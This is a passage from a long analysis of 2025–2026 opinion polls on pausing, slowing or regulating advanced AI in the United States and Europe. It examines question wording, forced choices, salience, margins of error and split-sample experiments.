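A poll that offers a middle answer can also overstate how many people hold a moderate opinion, because that answer is a comfortable choice for people who have no firm view or don't want to think about the question. Roser found that wording affected the size of the groups but not their order, and in all five surveys more Americans were negative about AI than positive.

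### Three policies, two at a time

AIPI's June poll also shows how far support for a halt depends on the alternative. It used forced choices, questions that make respondents pick between stated alternatives, although they could also answer "not sure". AIPI described three policies:

- **No regulation.** People who use AI models would be responsible for any illegal activity, and the companies that make the models would face no new rules.
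- **Guardrails.** Companies would have to build safety measures into their most advanced models, including measures to stop AI from being used to make bioweapons and from evading human control.
- **Temporary ban.** Building systems more powerful than today's would be illegal "for the time being", until research proved that they would be safe.

| Choice offered | Result | Not sure |
|---|---|---|
| Guardrails or no regulation | Guardrails, 78% to 8% | 14% |
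| Guardrails or temporary ban | Guardrails, 66% to 21% | 13% |
| Temporary ban or no regulation | Temporary ban, 63% to 17% | 19% |

Voters' support for the ban was 63% in one pairing and 21% in another, though the description of the ban was almost the same in both. Someone who saw only the last row of the table would conclude that Americans want a halt. The AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) interprets the 63% as "a refusal of the unregulated alternative more than a call for prohibition".

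The three results give a consistent ranking, with guardrails first, the ban second and no regulation last. Guardrails beat each rival head to head, which makes them a "Condorcet winner" in voting theory. That doesn't necessarily mean most voters like guardrails best, because the 78% and the 66% could be partly different people. The two groups must overlap by at least 78 + 66 − 100 = 44% of voters, so between 44% and 66% chose guardrails both times.

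Leaving out the "not sure" answers and assuming each voter has a consistent order of preference narrows the range. Guardrails then beat no regulation by 91% to 9% and the ban by 76% to 24%, and the ban beats no regulation by 79% to 21%. The overlap calculation gives 91 + 76 − 100 = 67%, so between 67% and 76% of voters put guardrails first.

The ban is the first choice of at most 24%, because only 24% prefer it to guardrails. Some of them might like no regulation even better, but only 9% prefer no regulation to guardrails. So at least 15% (24 − 9) put the ban first, and at most 9% put no regulation first.

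By the same figures, most people who put guardrails first would choose the ban if the only alternative were no regulation. In all, 79% prefer the ban to no regulation. Subtracting the 15% to 24% who put the ban first leaves 55% to 64% who rank guardrails first and the ban second. They make up between 72% and 84% of everyone who puts guardrails first.

Public First gave respondents a less lopsided choice than AIPI did. It mentioned large benefits in its Continue option and apparently did not rule out regulation, so people who wanted guardrails could choose that option more comfortably than AIPI's "no regulation". That may be why 61% of the Americans who picked a side in September chose Pause, while AIPI's ban got 79% against no regulation.

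In AIPI's poll, 21% wanted a ban even when they could choose guardrails instead, which gives a rough estimate of firm support for a halt. If that figure held for American adults in September, 27 of the 48 percentage points for the Pause option came from people who would have preferred rules or weren't sure. Firm support could easily be higher, because "pause" is a softer word than "illegal" and AIPI did its poll before the alarming news of late summer.

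#### Party differences and data centres

The lack of a middle option may also explain part of the gap between Harris and Trump voters in Public First's poll. Democrats and Republicans barely differed when AIPI offered guardrails. 82% of Democrats and 77% of Republicans chose them over no regulation, and 64% and 69% chose them over the ban. When the choice was only between the ban and no regulation, Democrats chose the ban by 73% to 11% and Republicans by 56% to 24%. The ban's lead was 30 points smaller among Republicans, similar to Public First's poll, where the Pause option's lead was 26 points smaller among Trump voters. Democrats and Republicans seem to want similar rules and to disagree more about what to do when rules aren't an option.

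AIPI found the same pattern for local data centres. Voters preferred banning them to allowing them with no AI-specific rules, by 57% to 21%. When the alternative was a data centre whose AI systems were subject to guardrails, support for the ban fell to 38%, and 47% preferred the regulated data centre. Guardrails beat a ban on more powerful AI by a much wider margin. Safety rules for AI models do little about noise or electricity bills, which may be why many voters still preferred to ban the data centres.

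### Too fast for most people

A simpler version of the argument rests on polls about the pace of AI. In AP-NORC's poll of 24 to 28 September, 64% of American adults said AI was developing too fast, 8% said too slowly, and about a quarter said the pace was right (Labow, 2026, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*). The 2,140 respondents came from a randomly recruited panel, not an opt-in one. Majorities of both Democrats (76%) and Republicans (54%) thought AI was developing too fast.

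The September news can't explain much of this. In February, 63% of Americans already thought AI was advancing too quickly and only 2% too slowly, according to Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly*.

AP-NORC's 64% is 16 points higher than the share who chose a pause in Public First's poll two weeks earlier. Apparently some Americans think AI is moving too fast but don't choose to pause it, as this view predicts. But supporters of a complete halt would also answer "too fast", so the 64% includes both people who want AI to slow down and people who want it to stop.

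The AP-NORC result also gives reason to doubt that people who want a slower pace split between Public First's two options. About a third of Americans thought the pace was right or too slow, and 31% chose Continue. These could be mostly the same people, in which case nearly everyone who wanted AI to slow down chose Pause or neither, and the lack of a middle option did little to increase the Continue share.

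Fox News asked registered voters to choose between a careful approach to AI development, to manage the risks, and rapid progress, to stay ahead of countries like China. Balara (2025), in *Voters say go slow on AI development*, reports that 8 in 10 chose the careful approach and 2 in 10 chose rapid progress. The pollsters interviewed 1,001 people, drawn at random from a national voter file, from 12 to 15 December 2025. An earlier poll, reported in Axios' *Americans to business* (2025), had a very similar result, with only 23% wanting companies to develop AI quickly even if that meant mistakes along the way.

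These questions have the opposite fault to Public First's. They offered slow and fast but not stop, so anyone who wanted a halt had to choose the careful approach. The results are good evidence that few Americans want a race, but not that people prefer slowing down to stopping. AIPI's pairing of guardrails with a ban and the CBS News poll are much more useful for that comparison.

### Rules, even at a cost

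A person can want stricter rules on AI without wanting a slower pace, or the reverse. Polls on rules find majorities at least as large as those on pace. In May 2026, Fox News found that 77% of registered voters thought it extremely or very urgent for the federal government to address AI regulation. When asked what regulation should put first, 80% chose protecting the public interest and 19% chose promoting innovation. In Rutgers University's *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge*, an August 2026 survey, a smaller majority of 59% wanted strict regulation, perhaps because "strictly regulated" is a stronger position. Another 25% wanted minimal regulation to promote innovation.

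Support was strongest for standards set outside the companies. In late September, a Quinnipiac University poll found that 86% of Americans supported independent safety standards for AI companies. Voters surveyed by AIPI preferred mandatory government review of advanced models to voluntary review by 65% to 22%.

Keeping AI under human control mattered to more people than innovation or competition with China. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026), the Associated Press story on the AP-NORC poll, reports that about 8 in 10 adults thought it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and about as many said the same about making worker protection a priority. About half gave that importance to promoting innovation, and slightly fewer to competing with China.

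Voters agree on the need for rules but disagree about who should write them. In the December Fox News poll, 28% wanted the technology industry to regulate AI, 26% the states, 24% Congress and 11% the president. In May, when voters could give a great deal of responsibility to more than one body, 54% gave it to the industry and 51% to the federal government. They were also divided over whether the United States should coordinate its regulation with other countries (51%) or act independently (49%). An international slowdown of the kind Amodei proposed would depend on that coordination.

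#### Europe

YouGov, a British polling company, asked people in seven EU countries, including France, Germany and Spain, whether effective regulation or the free development of AI was more important. The study seems to date from autumn 2025, since it mentions that year's Nobel Prize in economics. In each country, 55% to 73% chose regulation, "even if this slows down the development of AI", while 11% to 20% chose free development.

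YouGov told respondents the drawback of each option, slower development or a less regulated industry, which makes its majorities more convincing than those for regulation in the abstract. Its results also suggest that some people who want rules chose Continue in the September poll. At least 30.6% of respondents in every country chose Continue, but no more than 20% in France, Germany or Spain had told YouGov that free development mattered more. Unless opinion moved sharply towards free development between the two polls, at least a tenth of the public in each of those three countries chose Continue but did not want development to be free of regulation.

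A larger academic study, *Voters Want AI Regulated for Jobs, Not Just Safety* (Sacchi and Buzzelli, 2026), covers 24,493 respondents in 11 countries, including the United States, the UK, France and Germany. A majority in every country supported an independent authority to monitor and regulate generative AI, which produces text, images and other content. Support ranged from about 60% in Italy and South Korea to more than 80% in the UK.

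The study is fairly old. Sacchi and Buzzelli date the fieldwork to spring 2024 in their summary and to "between 2024 and 2025" in the article. The respondents answered before the September warnings, so those warnings did not prompt their support for an authority. AI was also far less capable then, and some respondents who were satisfied with a regulator might want a pause now.

Their reasons may also differ from the one given in the Pause option. Demand for strict rules on AI at work was highest when respondents imagined job losses that brought firms no extra profit, and it fell sharply when they imagined AI also creating new jobs. People worried about job losses want a say in how companies use AI, and halting more powerful models would do little about the losses that existing models can cause.

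The two European studies show that people in several of the six countries want AI regulated and would accept slower progress as a result. Neither study offered a halt as an alternative or covered Canada. Only American pollsters seem to have tested whether people would choose regulation over a pause.

### The reply from supporters of a pause

Supporters of a pause can answer that wanting rules and a slower pace is much closer to wanting a halt than it looks. A pause until rules exist is one way of slowing down, and it may be what many respondents have in mind. In the Verasight poll, 67% favoured a pause of this kind.

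The survey that Bryson Gillette ran for the Future of Life Institute (2025) supports this reply. Nearly three-quarters of adults backed slow, heavily regulated development, while 64% backed an immediate pause. The two shares add up to well over 100%, so more than a third of adults, and more than half of those who backed the pause, must have backed both. These people evidently did not see a pause and regulated development as incompatible.

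AIPI's own poll contains similar evidence. In it, 82% of voters agreed that companies should not build AI smarter than humans until they can show they can control it. At least 48% must have both agreed with that statement and chosen guardrails over a ban. If companies can't yet show this, the rule these voters want would stop work on such systems, even if it isn't called a ban.

A supporter of a pause can also object to how the AI Policy Institute (AIPI) described guardrails. Companies would have to prevent AI from evading human control, so respondents were choosing between safe AI now and safe AI later, and most unsurprisingly preferred not to wait. But proponents of regulation, according to AIPI's summary of their case, consider keeping AI under human control an unsolved problem. Fewer respondents might have chosen guardrails if the question had mentioned that.

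That objection has some merit, but AIPI's ban was also a pause until safety is proven, which is very close to the policy that supporters of a pause say people want. When offered both policies, voters preferred guardrails by three to one. The word "illegal" probably put some people off, but its effect would have to be very large to explain the whole 45-point gap. The 82% agreement is also weaker evidence than it looks, because respondents saw a single statement with no argument against it.

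The practical disagreement is over what companies should do while governments write the rules. Sanders and Casar's bill would stop advanced development in the meantime, and Amodei's proposals would only slow it. None of these polls gave respondents that choice, and a voter who prefers guardrails to a ban could reasonably accept either.

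## The view that the answers are weakly held

On this view, many people who chose the Pause option answered sincerely but never thought about the question again. Few voters care much about AI compared with other issues, and Public First asked about it in a week of frightening news, so the result may reflect a passing reaction.

### A fear that few voters rank high

Salience is how much an issue matters to people compared with other issues. The Argument, an American magazine, measured the salience of AI in a poll of 3,008 registered voters from 29 May to 3 June 2026. Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, reports that 27% thought AI was likely to make humanity extinct, while only 6% named AI as one of their two top issues. A quarter of all respondents thought extinction was likely but did not name AI among their top two issues.

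That leaves about 2% of voters who both expected extinction and ranked AI high, or roughly 7% of everyone who expected it. Among voters who did not expect extinction, about 5% ranked AI high. Both figures are rough because of rounding, but believing that AI will probably kill everyone seems to have made voters barely more likely to treat it as a priority. That is hard to reconcile with a deeply felt fear. However, the poll's exact wording is unconfirmed, and people who expect extinction in 200 years could reasonably worry more about paying rent this year.

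Many voters also seem to expect AI to affect other people more than themselves. In early April, YouGov (2026) found that 61% of Americans expected AI to affect society a lot, but only 19% expected it to affect their own lives a lot. In March, the Quinnipiac University Poll found that 70% of Americans thought AI would reduce the number of jobs, while 30% of employed people were concerned that it might make their own job obsolete. Jain argues that the danger stays theoretical for voters until they see its effects in their own lives.

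### What low salience means

Naming AI as one of two top issues is a demanding test, because prices and health care can easily fill both places. A voter who left AI out may still be quite sure that development should pause, since most people have firm opinions on many issues that don't decide their vote.

Low salience does affect how people act on their opinions. Voters who rank AI tenth are unlikely to punish a politician for ignoring it, which may be why so few of the Democrats Axios approached in August wanted to commit themselves. Low salience also makes improvised answers more likely. Someone who has never considered a pause has to form an opinion while reading the question, and in mid-September the first thing that came to mind could well have been a warning from an AI company.

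Jain compares AI with abortion. Polls showed that Americans didn't want the Supreme Court to overturn Roe v. Wade, the ruling that had protected abortion rights, but the polls gave little idea of how much overturning it would hurt Republicans in 2022. The comparison suggests that an opinion can be real for years before an event makes it matter. For AI, that event might be "a crisis", which another speaker in Jain's discussion feared.

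Jerusalem Demsas, the magazine's editor-in-chief, was less sure that voters' current answers would last. The poll found that voters would support a universal basic income if AI caused widespread harm, but Demsas pointed out that people may have very different payments in mind, such as $15,000 or $50,000. People asked about a pause of unstated length may likewise have different lengths in mind. Support could fall once people hear the details, and a poll on the general idea can't measure by how much.

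### Asking the same people twice

Asking people the same question again later can show whether their opinions are settled. The Annenberg Public Policy Center interviewed 1,241 American adults in February or March 2026 and again in June or July. Both times it asked whether AI's impact on the United States over the next ten years would be positive or negative.

The correlation between Americans' first and second answers about what they expected from AI was 0.64. Random answers would have given a correlation close to 0, and it would have been 1 if everyone had repeated their first answer. The correlation was similar, at 0.66, when people reported how often they had used AI in the past month, which takes only memory.

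The 0.64 is probably a little too high. It covers only 1,089 of the 1,241 people, most likely because the others, who have the least settled views, said "not sure" at least once. Even so, it is good evidence that most Americans don't make up an opinion about AI on the spot. It is weaker evidence about a pause, because nobody appears to have asked the same people about a pause twice, and a policy is less familiar than the general question of whether AI will do good or harm.

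The same survey found that opinion can change quickly on a more concrete matter. Opposition to new data centres in people's own area rose from 48.9% to 60.6% in about four months, well before the September warnings. Expectations of AI in general hardly changed over the same period. This fits Jain's argument, since data centres are one of the few parts of the AI industry that can appear near people's homes.

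### Before and after the warnings

If the September news produced the preference for a pause, it should also have moved answers to other questions about AI. The best check is a question that a pollster asked in the same words before and after the warnings. Each poll has its own sampling error, so the margin on a change is wider than the margin on either poll:

√(*m*₁² + *m*₂²),

where *m*₁ and *m*₂ are the two polls' margins of error. Two polls with margins of 3.3 points give a margin of 4.7 on the change between them.

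Quinnipiac asked in March and again in late September whether AI would do more harm than good in people's day-to-day lives. The share expecting more harm fell from 55% to 53%, and the share expecting more good stayed at 34%. The March poll of 1,397 adults had a margin of error of 3.3 points. The September sample size is unconfirmed, but a 2-point fall would be within the margin of error for any sample of a normal size. Quinnipiac describes the result as "little changed".

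The news agency Reuters has a series with a shorter gap. *Americans grow wary as AI anxiety hits new high* (Reuters, 2026) covers a poll by the research company Ipsos that ended on 20 September, five days after Public First finished. In it, 39% of Americans said AI was having a negative impact on society, up from 36% in August and the highest figure since the series began in March. The poll had 1,277 respondents and a margin of error of 3 points. If the August margin was the same, the margin on the change is 4.2 points, so the 3-point rise to a "new high" could be due to chance.

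The table compares these changes with others that ended before September. The Gallup figures come from *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026). Their margin of error is an estimate that assumes samples of about 3,270 people, the number Roser gives for 2026.

| Poll and answer | Earlier share | Later share | Change (points) | Margin on the change | More than chance? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Across the September warnings** | | | | | |
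| Quinnipiac University Poll, more harm than good | 55% (March 2026) | 53% (September 2026) | −2 | about 4.7 | No |
| Reuters, negative impact on society | 36% (August 2026) | 39% (September 2026) | +3 | about 4.2 | No |
| **Before the warnings** | | | | | |
| Quinnipiac University Poll, more harm than good | 44% (April 2025) | 55% (March 2026) | +11 | about 4.7 | Yes |
| Gallup, more harm than good | 31% (2025) | 39% (May 2026) | +8 | about 3 | Yes |
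| Annenberg Public Policy Center, negative impact on the US | 41.9% (spring 2026) | 39.5% (summer 2026) | −2.4 | 4.8 | No |
| Annenberg Public Policy Center, too little regulation | 65.4% (spring 2026) | 67.9% (summer 2026) | +2.5 | 4.7 | No |
| Annenberg Public Policy Center, against local data centres | 48.9% (spring 2026) | 60.6% (summer 2026) | +11.8 | 4.9 | Yes |

Neither comparison of answers before and after the warnings shows a change larger than chance could explain, and the two changes are in opposite directions. Both polls could have missed a shift of 3 or 4 points, but at least one would almost certainly have detected a shift of 10 points unless it faded within days.

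YouGov's polls are the main evidence for a sudden jump. Its *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026), based on interviews from 18 to 21 September, reports that 53% of Democrats, 45% of independents and 29% of Republicans called the risks of AI very serious. YouGov's *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI* appeared in the week of the warnings. The size of the rise in concern and the date it is measured from are unconfirmed in both countries. "Quickly" could mean a jump over two weeks or a climb over a year, and only the jump would support the view that Public First caught a passing mood.

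### A rise that began earlier

A before-and-after comparison can mislead if opinion was already moving, so a third, earlier reading helps. In Quinnipiac's polls, the share of Americans who expected AI to do more harm than good rose by about a point a month between April 2025 and March 2026. At that rate, it would have reached about 61% by late September. It was actually 53%, so the September poll shows neither a jump nor a continuation of the earlier trend.

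Gallup found a similar rise over the same year, and it was largest among young adults. The share of people aged 18 to 29 who thought AI did more harm than good rose from 27% in 2024 to 47% by May 2026. *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (McClain and Park, 2026) also reports rising concern in this group and links it to jobs. A frightening week in September can't explain these increases, because they came before it.

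The Gallup series also gives some support to the idea that opinion is unsettled. Among all adults, the share who saw more harm than good was 40% in 2023, fell to 31% by 2025 and then rose to 39%. Concern that AI would end the human race also fell and then rose. In YouGov (2023), 43% apparently said they were "very" or "somewhat" concerned about this. A year later the figure was 36%, according to MarketingProfs' *How Concerned Are Americans About AI*. That 7-point fall is too large to be chance, and by mid-2025 YouGov was reporting an increase. These polls were months or years apart, however, so they can't show whether opinion ever changes as fast as one week's headlines.

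Liberals and conservatives now differ more in how much they worry about AI. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* puts concern among liberals at 42% in 2023 and 61% in September 2026, while concern among conservatives went from 45% to 44%. The sizes of these groups are unconfirmed, but the 19-point rise among liberals is more than chance would produce in any reasonable sample, while the 1-point fall among conservatives could be chance. When an issue splits people by ideology, some of them are probably taking their opinion from politicians they trust. Such opinions can be quite durable, even if the people who hold them haven't thought hard about AI.

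The usual reply to the argument from timing is that concern was already high before September, and earlier polls support this. In April, 75% of Americans told YouGov that AI should be more regulated. Tech Newsday's *Majority of Americans say AI is moving too fast, poll finds* (2026) reports a May poll in which 71% said AI was moving too fast. That is higher than the 64% Ortutay and Sanders give for late September, though different pollsters ran the two polls.

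Worry was also building in Britain before the warnings. Ipsos' *Britain's tech anxiety reaches record levels as public scepticism grows* (2026) previews a large annual survey whose interviews had almost certainly finished before Jacob Coxon resigned. The survey covers technology in general, so it can't show how much of the anxiety was about AI.

### How much the news could have moved the result

A small effect on opinion can have a larger effect on the Lead, because a person who switches sides changes both shares. If the news moved *x* percentage points of the public from the Continue option to the Pause option, the Lead without the news would have been

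Lead − 2*x*.

If the 3-point rise in the Reuters series was real, and everyone behind it switched from Continue to Pause, the American Lead would have been 17 − 6 = 11 points without the news. At the top of its margin of error, the rise could have been 7.2 points, and the Lead would have been just under 3 points. Even in that extreme case, Pause would still have come first in the United States.

The lead is less secure in the other countries. The published ranges allow a lead as small as 5.3 points, which could have been created by fewer than 3% of a country's people switching sides. No question asked repeatedly, with published figures, appears to cover September in the UK, Germany, Spain, Canada or France. The news could therefore have decided which option came first in one or two of the six countries, although American opinion shows no sign of a large effect.

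This calculation uses the change in how people see AI to estimate the change in what they want done about it, but one can change without the other. Someone who had distrusted AI for years might have thought a pause was a fringe idea until the head of an AI company called for a slowdown. They would then answer Public First's question differently but still give the same answer to Quinnipiac's question about harm. The Reuters poll found that 69% of Americans had followed the news about companies calling for slower development, and that 55% thought slowing down would be good, against 13% who thought it would be bad. Reuters gives no earlier figure for the 55%, so it's impossible to tell how much of that support was new.

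The 2025 polls by Verasight and Bryson Gillette are better evidence on this point than any question about harm. They found large majorities for a pause, which makes it unlikely that the preference began with the news. Their questions were different from Public First's, however, so they can't show that the Lead would have been 17 points in August.

### October and after

ABC News' *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* (2026) reports an Ipsos poll of 2,545 American adults, conducted from 9 to 13 October, four weeks after Public First's fieldwork. 57% said AI was bad for society and 42% said it was good. A third saw a high risk that AI would lead to human extinction. Negative opinion was still common, but without an earlier poll that used the same question, the figures can't show whether it had risen or fallen since September.

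Americans were far more evenly divided about their own lives, with 50% saying AI was good for them personally and 49% saying it was bad. The gap that YouGov found in April between people's views of AI's effect on society and on their own lives was still there after the warnings. This is a reason to doubt that AI became much more salient. The Argument's question about top issues would be a better test, but no one appears to have repeated it.

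The October poll also gives a rough idea of what people without a firm opinion think. In the September Reuters poll, 39% called AI's impact negative, 11% called it positive, and the other half, according to Reuters, were unsure or didn't answer. In October, almost everyone took a side. The negative share was 18 points higher than in September and the positive share was 31 points higher, so people who avoid the question seem to lean towards a good opinion of AI when pressed. But the two questions weren't the same, and some people may have changed their minds in between.

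If Public First's undecided Americans leaned the same way, about 13 of their 21 percentage points would go to continuing and 8 to pausing. The result would then be 56% to 44% for a pause, and the lead would shrink from 17 points to about 12.

YouGov's *Britons are concerned about AI* reported in late October that people in Britain were still concerned, especially about privacy and trust, and that half of them used AI every week. No pollster appears to have repeated a pre-September question in any of the six countries in November or early December, and none seems to have asked Public First's own question again.

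## How the wording shapes the answer

The September news moved American opinion by a few points at most, but a question's wording can move answers far more. Between 11 and 14 September, YouGov asked 2,161 German voters about a temporary pause for especially powerful AI systems. According to *Große Mehrheit für Pause in der KI-Entwicklung* (2026) ("Large majority for a pause in AI development"), by the Protestant news agency epd, 64% were for it, 20% were against and 17% didn't know. Public First, which was interviewing Germans on two of the same days, found that at most 50.8% supported a pause.

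Support for a pause was therefore at least 13 points higher in YouGov's poll, with a margin of error on that gap of about 4 points, even with a generous allowance for weighting. Most of the gap probably comes from differences in the questions. YouGov also interviewed eligible voters rather than all adults, and the firms use different panels, but neither difference is likely to account for 13 points.

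### Two reasons tied to two policies

Public First asked people to choose between pausing because AI is good enough and continuing because of the benefits, so each option combined a policy with a reason. Survey researchers call a question double-barrelled when it asks about two things but allows only one answer, and they usually advise splitting it.

Many reasonable people fit neither option. Someone who finds chatbots too unreliable to be called good enough may still fear a more powerful version, but can choose a pause only by agreeing that today's AI is good enough. A programmer who loves today's models may agree that they are good enough and still want better ones. Another person may expect little benefit from advanced AI but want American companies to continue because Chinese companies will, and may think a pause would increase the danger. The two reasons also don't conflict, so a respondent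 can believe both.

Most of these people probably answered based on the policy and ignored the reason, since the policy is the part with consequences. Others may be in the Undecided share. The American 48% is therefore a poor measure of how many people think AI is good enough.

The reason given for a policy can still raise or lower support for it. Engagious (2026), a firm that tests political messages, tested arguments against AI in August. The argument that AI is making people dumber did badly because users didn't think this was true of them. "AI is dehumanizing" did much better. "Good enough" could have raised support by attracting satisfied users, or lowered it by putting off people who think AI works poorly. Nobody appears to have tested the phrase, so the direction of its effect is unknown.

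The effect of promising large benefits in the Continue option is easier to judge. *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability* (Brodeur, Cook and Valenta, 2025) reports an experiment that presented AI's effect on the environment to 2,142 Americans as either good or bad. The positive message lowered support for regulating AI and raised support for subsidising its use. The environment is a narrow topic, and regulation isn't a pause, but the result suggests that mentioning benefits took some support away from the Pause option.

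### Details left to the imagination

Public First apparently gave no details of the pause, so each respondent could imagine the version they liked best. This probably raised the share who favored a pause, because any detail would have given some respondents a reason to object.

Answers could depend a good deal on whether the pause is voluntary or required by the government. Rethink Priorities (2023), an American research group, found in April 2023 that Democrats were keener than Republicans on a federal agency for AI, but found no difference between the parties over a pause. One explanation it offered is that people pictured companies choosing to pause. If so, the words "the government should require" would have reduced support among Republicans.

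The place a question asks about also matters. CeSIA's *Seuls 8 % des Français veulent accélérer l'IA* ("Only 8% of the French want to speed up AI") reports a poll that the French organisation commissioned from OpinionWay, apparently about AI development in France and Europe. In that poll, 42% wanted to slow development strongly or pause it temporarily, whereas Public First found 48.3% of the French in favour of a pause alone. The French may be less willing to stop if American companies can carry on, but the date of the OpinionWay poll and its other answers are unconfirmed.

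No pollster seems to have tested how the length of a pause affects support for it, but Rethink Priorities showed that answers can depend heavily on the period a question specifies. When it asked about human extinction from AI, 9% thought it at least moderately likely within 10 years and 22% within 50. In the same month, YouGov asked without a time limit, and 44% called extinction at least somewhat likely. The two firms used different answer scales, so the time limit explains only part of the difference. Support could well differ in the same way between a six-month pause and an indefinite one.

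In Engagious' tests, even participants who disliked AI worried that the government would enforce rules incompetently. One woman asked, "Who's regulating the regulators?"

#### China

The best evidence about China comes from Public First's own survey. Goddard (2026), in *China Fears Drive Polarization On AI Regulations*, quotes Politico's finding that Americans are "split on whether it's acceptable to slow down and potentially fall behind". Safety led by only 6 points on that question, while the Pause option led by 17 among the same people. Slowing down for safety is a milder request than a pause and should have been more popular, so the mention of falling behind most likely explains its smaller lead.

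If about one respondent in 18 switched sides, that would produce the 11-point difference. Pausing leads by 11 points or less in at least one of the six countries, so an effect of that size would leave that country evenly divided or in favour of continuing. It is unclear whether Europeans would react as strongly, since pausing has a smaller lead among them.

Other polls give mixed evidence on how much the wording matters. In the December 2025 poll that Balara reported, the reason for moving fast was to stay ahead of China. In the 2025 Axios Harris poll, moving fast came with the risk of mistakes, according to The Daily Beast's *Americans Want Companies to Pump the Brakes on AI* (2025). About 2 in 10 people chose speed in each poll, although the first wording made it sound much more appealing. In April 2026, a majority preferred stricter rules even if the United States might lose its lead,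 according to Change Research's *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* (2026).

America's New Majority Project, a conservative polling project, asked the same people the same question before and after they considered the threat of China becoming the world leader in AI. Afterward, 33% wanted policies for developing AI as quickly as possible. The project calls this a 14% increase, which most likely means a rise of 14 percentage points, from 19%. The survey is undated and may be several years old. People who answer the same question twice can also guess what the pollster is testing.

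A promise that China would pause too might not help much either. The same project found that 74% of Americans did not trust the Chinese Communist Party to comply with an agreement limiting AI. Engagious met some conservative men who feared that nothing would bind China if the United States regulated itself, but most of them supported a binding international agreement. Fox News (2026) found that 6 in 10 Democrats favoured coordinating AI rules with other countries, while 6 in 10 Republicans favoured acting alone. An international pause would probably gain some supporters and lose others, but a pause that explicitly left China out would almost certainly be less popular in the United States than the one Public First described.

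### The main questions side by side

The exact text is available only for Verasight's question. The other rows of this table rely on reports, slides or paraphrases.

| Question | What would stop, and until when | Arguments or conditions | Answers offered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public First, September 2026 | More powerful AI, with no end stated | A reason for each side | Pause or continue; the form of "don't know" is unconfirmed |
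| Verasight, summer 2025 | AI that can "outperform humans at most tasks", until there are stronger regulations | "Some experts" have proposed it | Strongly or somewhat favor, strongly or somewhat oppose, not sure |
| Bryson Gillette for the Future of Life Institute, autumn 2025 | Advanced AI, immediately, "until safety is proven" | Long descriptions of AI, with benefits and risks, earlier in the survey | Five-point scale with a neutral midpoint, and not sure |
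| YouGov in Germany, September 2026 | Especially powerful AI, temporarily | Applies if experts gravely doubt that the risks can be controlled | For, against, don't know |

All of these pollsters except Public First asked about one proposal at a time. Decades of survey research show that some people agree with almost anything a pollster puts to them, especially if they know or care little about the subject. This is called agreement bias.

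The least informed group in Bryson Gillette's results is a likely example. The group liked the idea of an immediate pause, but 39% of its members supported unrestricted development, a larger share than in most other groups. The report doesn't say how many in the group supported a pause, but if more than 61% did, some people must have supported both.

A forced choice removes most of this bias, so Public First's lower pause share is probably closer to what people would choose in a real decision. But people who read answers on a screen tend to favour the first one, so if the Pause option always came first, it gained a little support.

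#### Conditions

Verasight's condition sets when a pause would end, so a respondent who expects new regulations next year can support it as a short delay. YouGov's question in Germany was about starting a pause if experts gravely doubt that the risks can be controlled. This condition affects the answer more, because respondents had to assume the main argument for a pause. Even people who think the experts are exaggerating could say yes.

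Conditions matter because only a minority of people want advanced AI stopped forever. When Bryson Gillette offered several answers about superhuman AI, 64% of adults said it should never be developed or should first be confirmed safe and controllable. Since 30% chose "never", about 34% would accept it with proof of safety and control. Future of Life Institute's *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025) mentions both positions in its title, but a yes-or-no question about a pause until safety is proven would count them together. Public First apparently stated no condition, which probably lowered the share of people who supported a pause.

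#### "Not sure"

An easy Undecided option can shrink both sides, but it doesn't explain why Public First found less support for a pause. Its American pause share was 19 points lower than Verasight's, while the share on the other side was 15 points higher and the Undecided share was only 4 points higher. One would expect most of the difference to go to the other side when the question gives a good reason for choosing the alternative to a pause.

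### What the experiments found

A split-sample experiment gives randomly chosen groups different versions of a question, so any difference in their answers larger than sampling error must come from the wording. The only such test of a question about pausing AI appears to be more than three years old.

After the open letter of March 2023, YouGov asked 20,810 American adults whether they supported a six-month pause on some kinds of AI development. The question mentioned that more than 1,000 technology leaders had signed the letter and quoted their fear of "profound risks". Critics complained that this was one-sided. In a second poll, from 7 to 11 April, YouGov randomly gave each of 1,000 adult citizens the original question, a version without arguments, or a version that added the critics' view that the letter overstated the risks and threatened enormous benefits.

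Rethink Priorities polled 2,444 adults later in April. It told them that "some" technology leaders had signed, to reduce the pressure to agree with those leaders, and included a short opposing view.

| Version, all from April 2023 | Support | Oppose | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| YouGov, first poll, letter mentioned | 69% | 13% | 18% |
| YouGov, second poll, letter mentioned | 61% | 19% | 20% |
| YouGov, second poll, no arguments | 57% | 22% | 21% |
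| YouGov, second poll, letter and critics | 60% | 20% | 20% |
| Rethink Priorities, "some" leaders and an opposing view | 51% | 25% | 24% |

YouGov's experiment was too small to establish its conclusion that "question wording seems to have little effect here". With about 333 people per version, the margin of error on the difference between two versions is 7.5 points, so the experiment could easily have missed a real effect of 5 or 6 points. YouGov would have needed about 1,160 people per version for a 4-point difference to exceed the margin. But the experiment would have detected a huge effect, so an appeal to experts probably explains at most a small part of the 19-point gap between Verasight's 67% and Public First's 48%.

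The first two rows of the table are more surprising, because YouGov used the same words both times and support still fell by 8 points within weeks. That is more than chance would usually produce. The first poll came soon after the letter, when the news was fresh. In the second poll, unlike the first, people had already answered questions about human extinction. There is no sign that those questions raised support for a pause, though one might expect them to. This is mildly reassuring about Public First's survey, in which the extinction question may have come before the pause question.

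YouGov also changed how it asked about extinction itself. It moved the pause question to the end, listed AI among nine possible causes and let people call extinction by AI impossible before asking how concerned they were. The share who were very or somewhat concerned was 46% in both polls, but this figure may be less stable than it looks, because YouGov made several changes at once and some may have cancelled others out. Naming a cause seems to raise concern, since only 43% were concerned about the end of humanity in general, compared with 46% about AI causing it.

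Rethink Priorities found 51% support, 9 points below YouGov's version with critics, which is also a larger gap than chance would explain. It attributed the lower support to its more neutral wording. That is plausible, but recruiting people from a different site and offering a neutral answer may also have contributed. It warned that on such an unfamiliar subject some answers might be "pseudo-opinions", which people make up because a pollster has asked.

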